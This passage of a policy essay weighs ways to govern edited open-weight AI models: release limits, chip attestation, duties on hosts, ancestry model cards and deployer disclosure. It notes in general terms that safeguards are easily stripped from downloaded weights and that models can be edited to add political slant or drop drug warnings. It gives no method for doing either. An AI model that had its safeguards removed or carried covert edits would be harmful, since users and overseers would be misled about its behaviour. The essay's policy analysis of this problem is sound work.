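I think the EU's new duty to cooperate is a step in the right direction because it keeps the original provider involved after someone else takes over, though this conclusion doesn't follow from the game alone. The opt-out weakens the duty, because a provider that forbids high-risk uses can keep the revenue from ordinary ones and leave anyone who ignores the ban to manage the risk without help.

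### Limits on release

Governments could stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, or require them to offer hosted access first. Withholding the weights is the only remedy that works against someone determined to modify a model, because current safeguards are easy to remove once someone has the weights.

Gomes objects that restrictions would move risk instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those have regions with the chips used for AI. For other countries, a downloaded model may be the only alternative to depending on a foreign company. If downloads are restricted, he expects people to turn to informal channels and less regulated suppliers. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff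 were using prohibited AI tools.

Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns model weights. The more direct reply is that a limit could apply only above a certain level of dangerous capability, which would leave smaller models available to a hospital in a country without data centres. This would help against misuse of the most capable models, but it wouldn't stop people from editing a model to add political slant or remove drug warnings, because the models they have already downloaded are good enough for that.

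### Hardware attestation

Gomes would prefer to put controls in the chips. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of what it ran, which an outsider can verify. Chips could log training runs and limit the computing power available to anyone who refuses to keep such records.

He acknowledges problems with older hardware, operating the system at scale and civil liberties. Local editing poses a more basic problem, because a good graphics card can erase a concept from a model in seconds. Any limit low enough to stop that would also stop people from playing video games, and logging every small job on every private computer would be mass surveillance. Neither measure would cover the hundreds of millions of existing cards.

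Attestation is more promising as a way to prove to users which model a server runs. It would stop a deployer from publishing one version and running another, though it wouldn't prevent edits. A secretive deployer would not offer the proof, so the proof would have to be a condition of public contracts or of use in courts and hospitals.

### Duties on model hosts

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is whoever uploads it, not the site that stores it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with reports of illegal content but doesn't make them search for it, and a model without refusals isn't necessarily illegal.

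A stronger duty on hosts would take advantage of concentrated distribution, since three accounts were responsible for half the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census. The main objection is that copies move to other hosts, as they did after Civitai's ban. A host that feared fines might also remove models used by toxicologists along with those used by fraudsters.

Small obstacles still matter for the many people who download whatever is easiest to find. A host could help without judging content. It could refuse to list a language model unless the uploader names its parent, then compare a sample of the weights with the named parent's. Ancestry tests are accurate enough to catch most false entries, though researchers have so far tried them on small benchmarks. I would start with this requirement because it places little burden on honest uploaders and makes every other kind of audit easier.

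### Ancestry and safety cards

Chae and colleagues propose a standard model card that prioritises a model's origins over its abilities. It would name the parent model, any other models that wrote or graded the training examples, and the source of the model's refusals and other trained behaviour. It would also describe safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They want the card to come with standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models.

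Uploaders can lie on a model card, and those with the most to hide have the strongest incentive to do so. Many honest uploaders also don't know the answers, especially about which models generated their training examples.

Auditors can check the named parent model against the weights, so lying about it is risky. The other entries are harder to verify, but a false statement on a required card would at least give a regulator or an injured customer specific grounds to act. Most modifiers can currently leave the card blank without breaking any rule. There is also no official format. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

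### Duties on deployers

A deployer can be found, knows what the model is for and can switch it off. The law could require organisations that serve the public to disclose any content or value edits they know of, keep the digest of the model they run, and repeat a short set of tests after each change. Under these rules, the school would have to tell parents that its chatbot leaves out contraception. If it also tested questions on infections before and after the edit, it might discover that the edit had removed those answers too.

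Such duties would fall on people who often know least about the model. A clinic at the end of a long chain can't disclose an edit that nobody told it about, and the backfiring result is a reason not to regulate the end of the chain alone. Both problems would shrink if hosts checked ancestry and modifiers had to fill in model cards, because the clinic could then choose a variant with a known history. A small clinic could also rely on tests that others have run on the same file.

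Disclosure rules have little force when the deployer is the government that would enforce them. A ministry that edits a model to make its pension reform look sensible can exempt itself or describe the edit as a correction. Citizens would then depend on outsiders to find the slant, and those outsiders would need access to the weights or, without it, would have to ask the model a great many questions.
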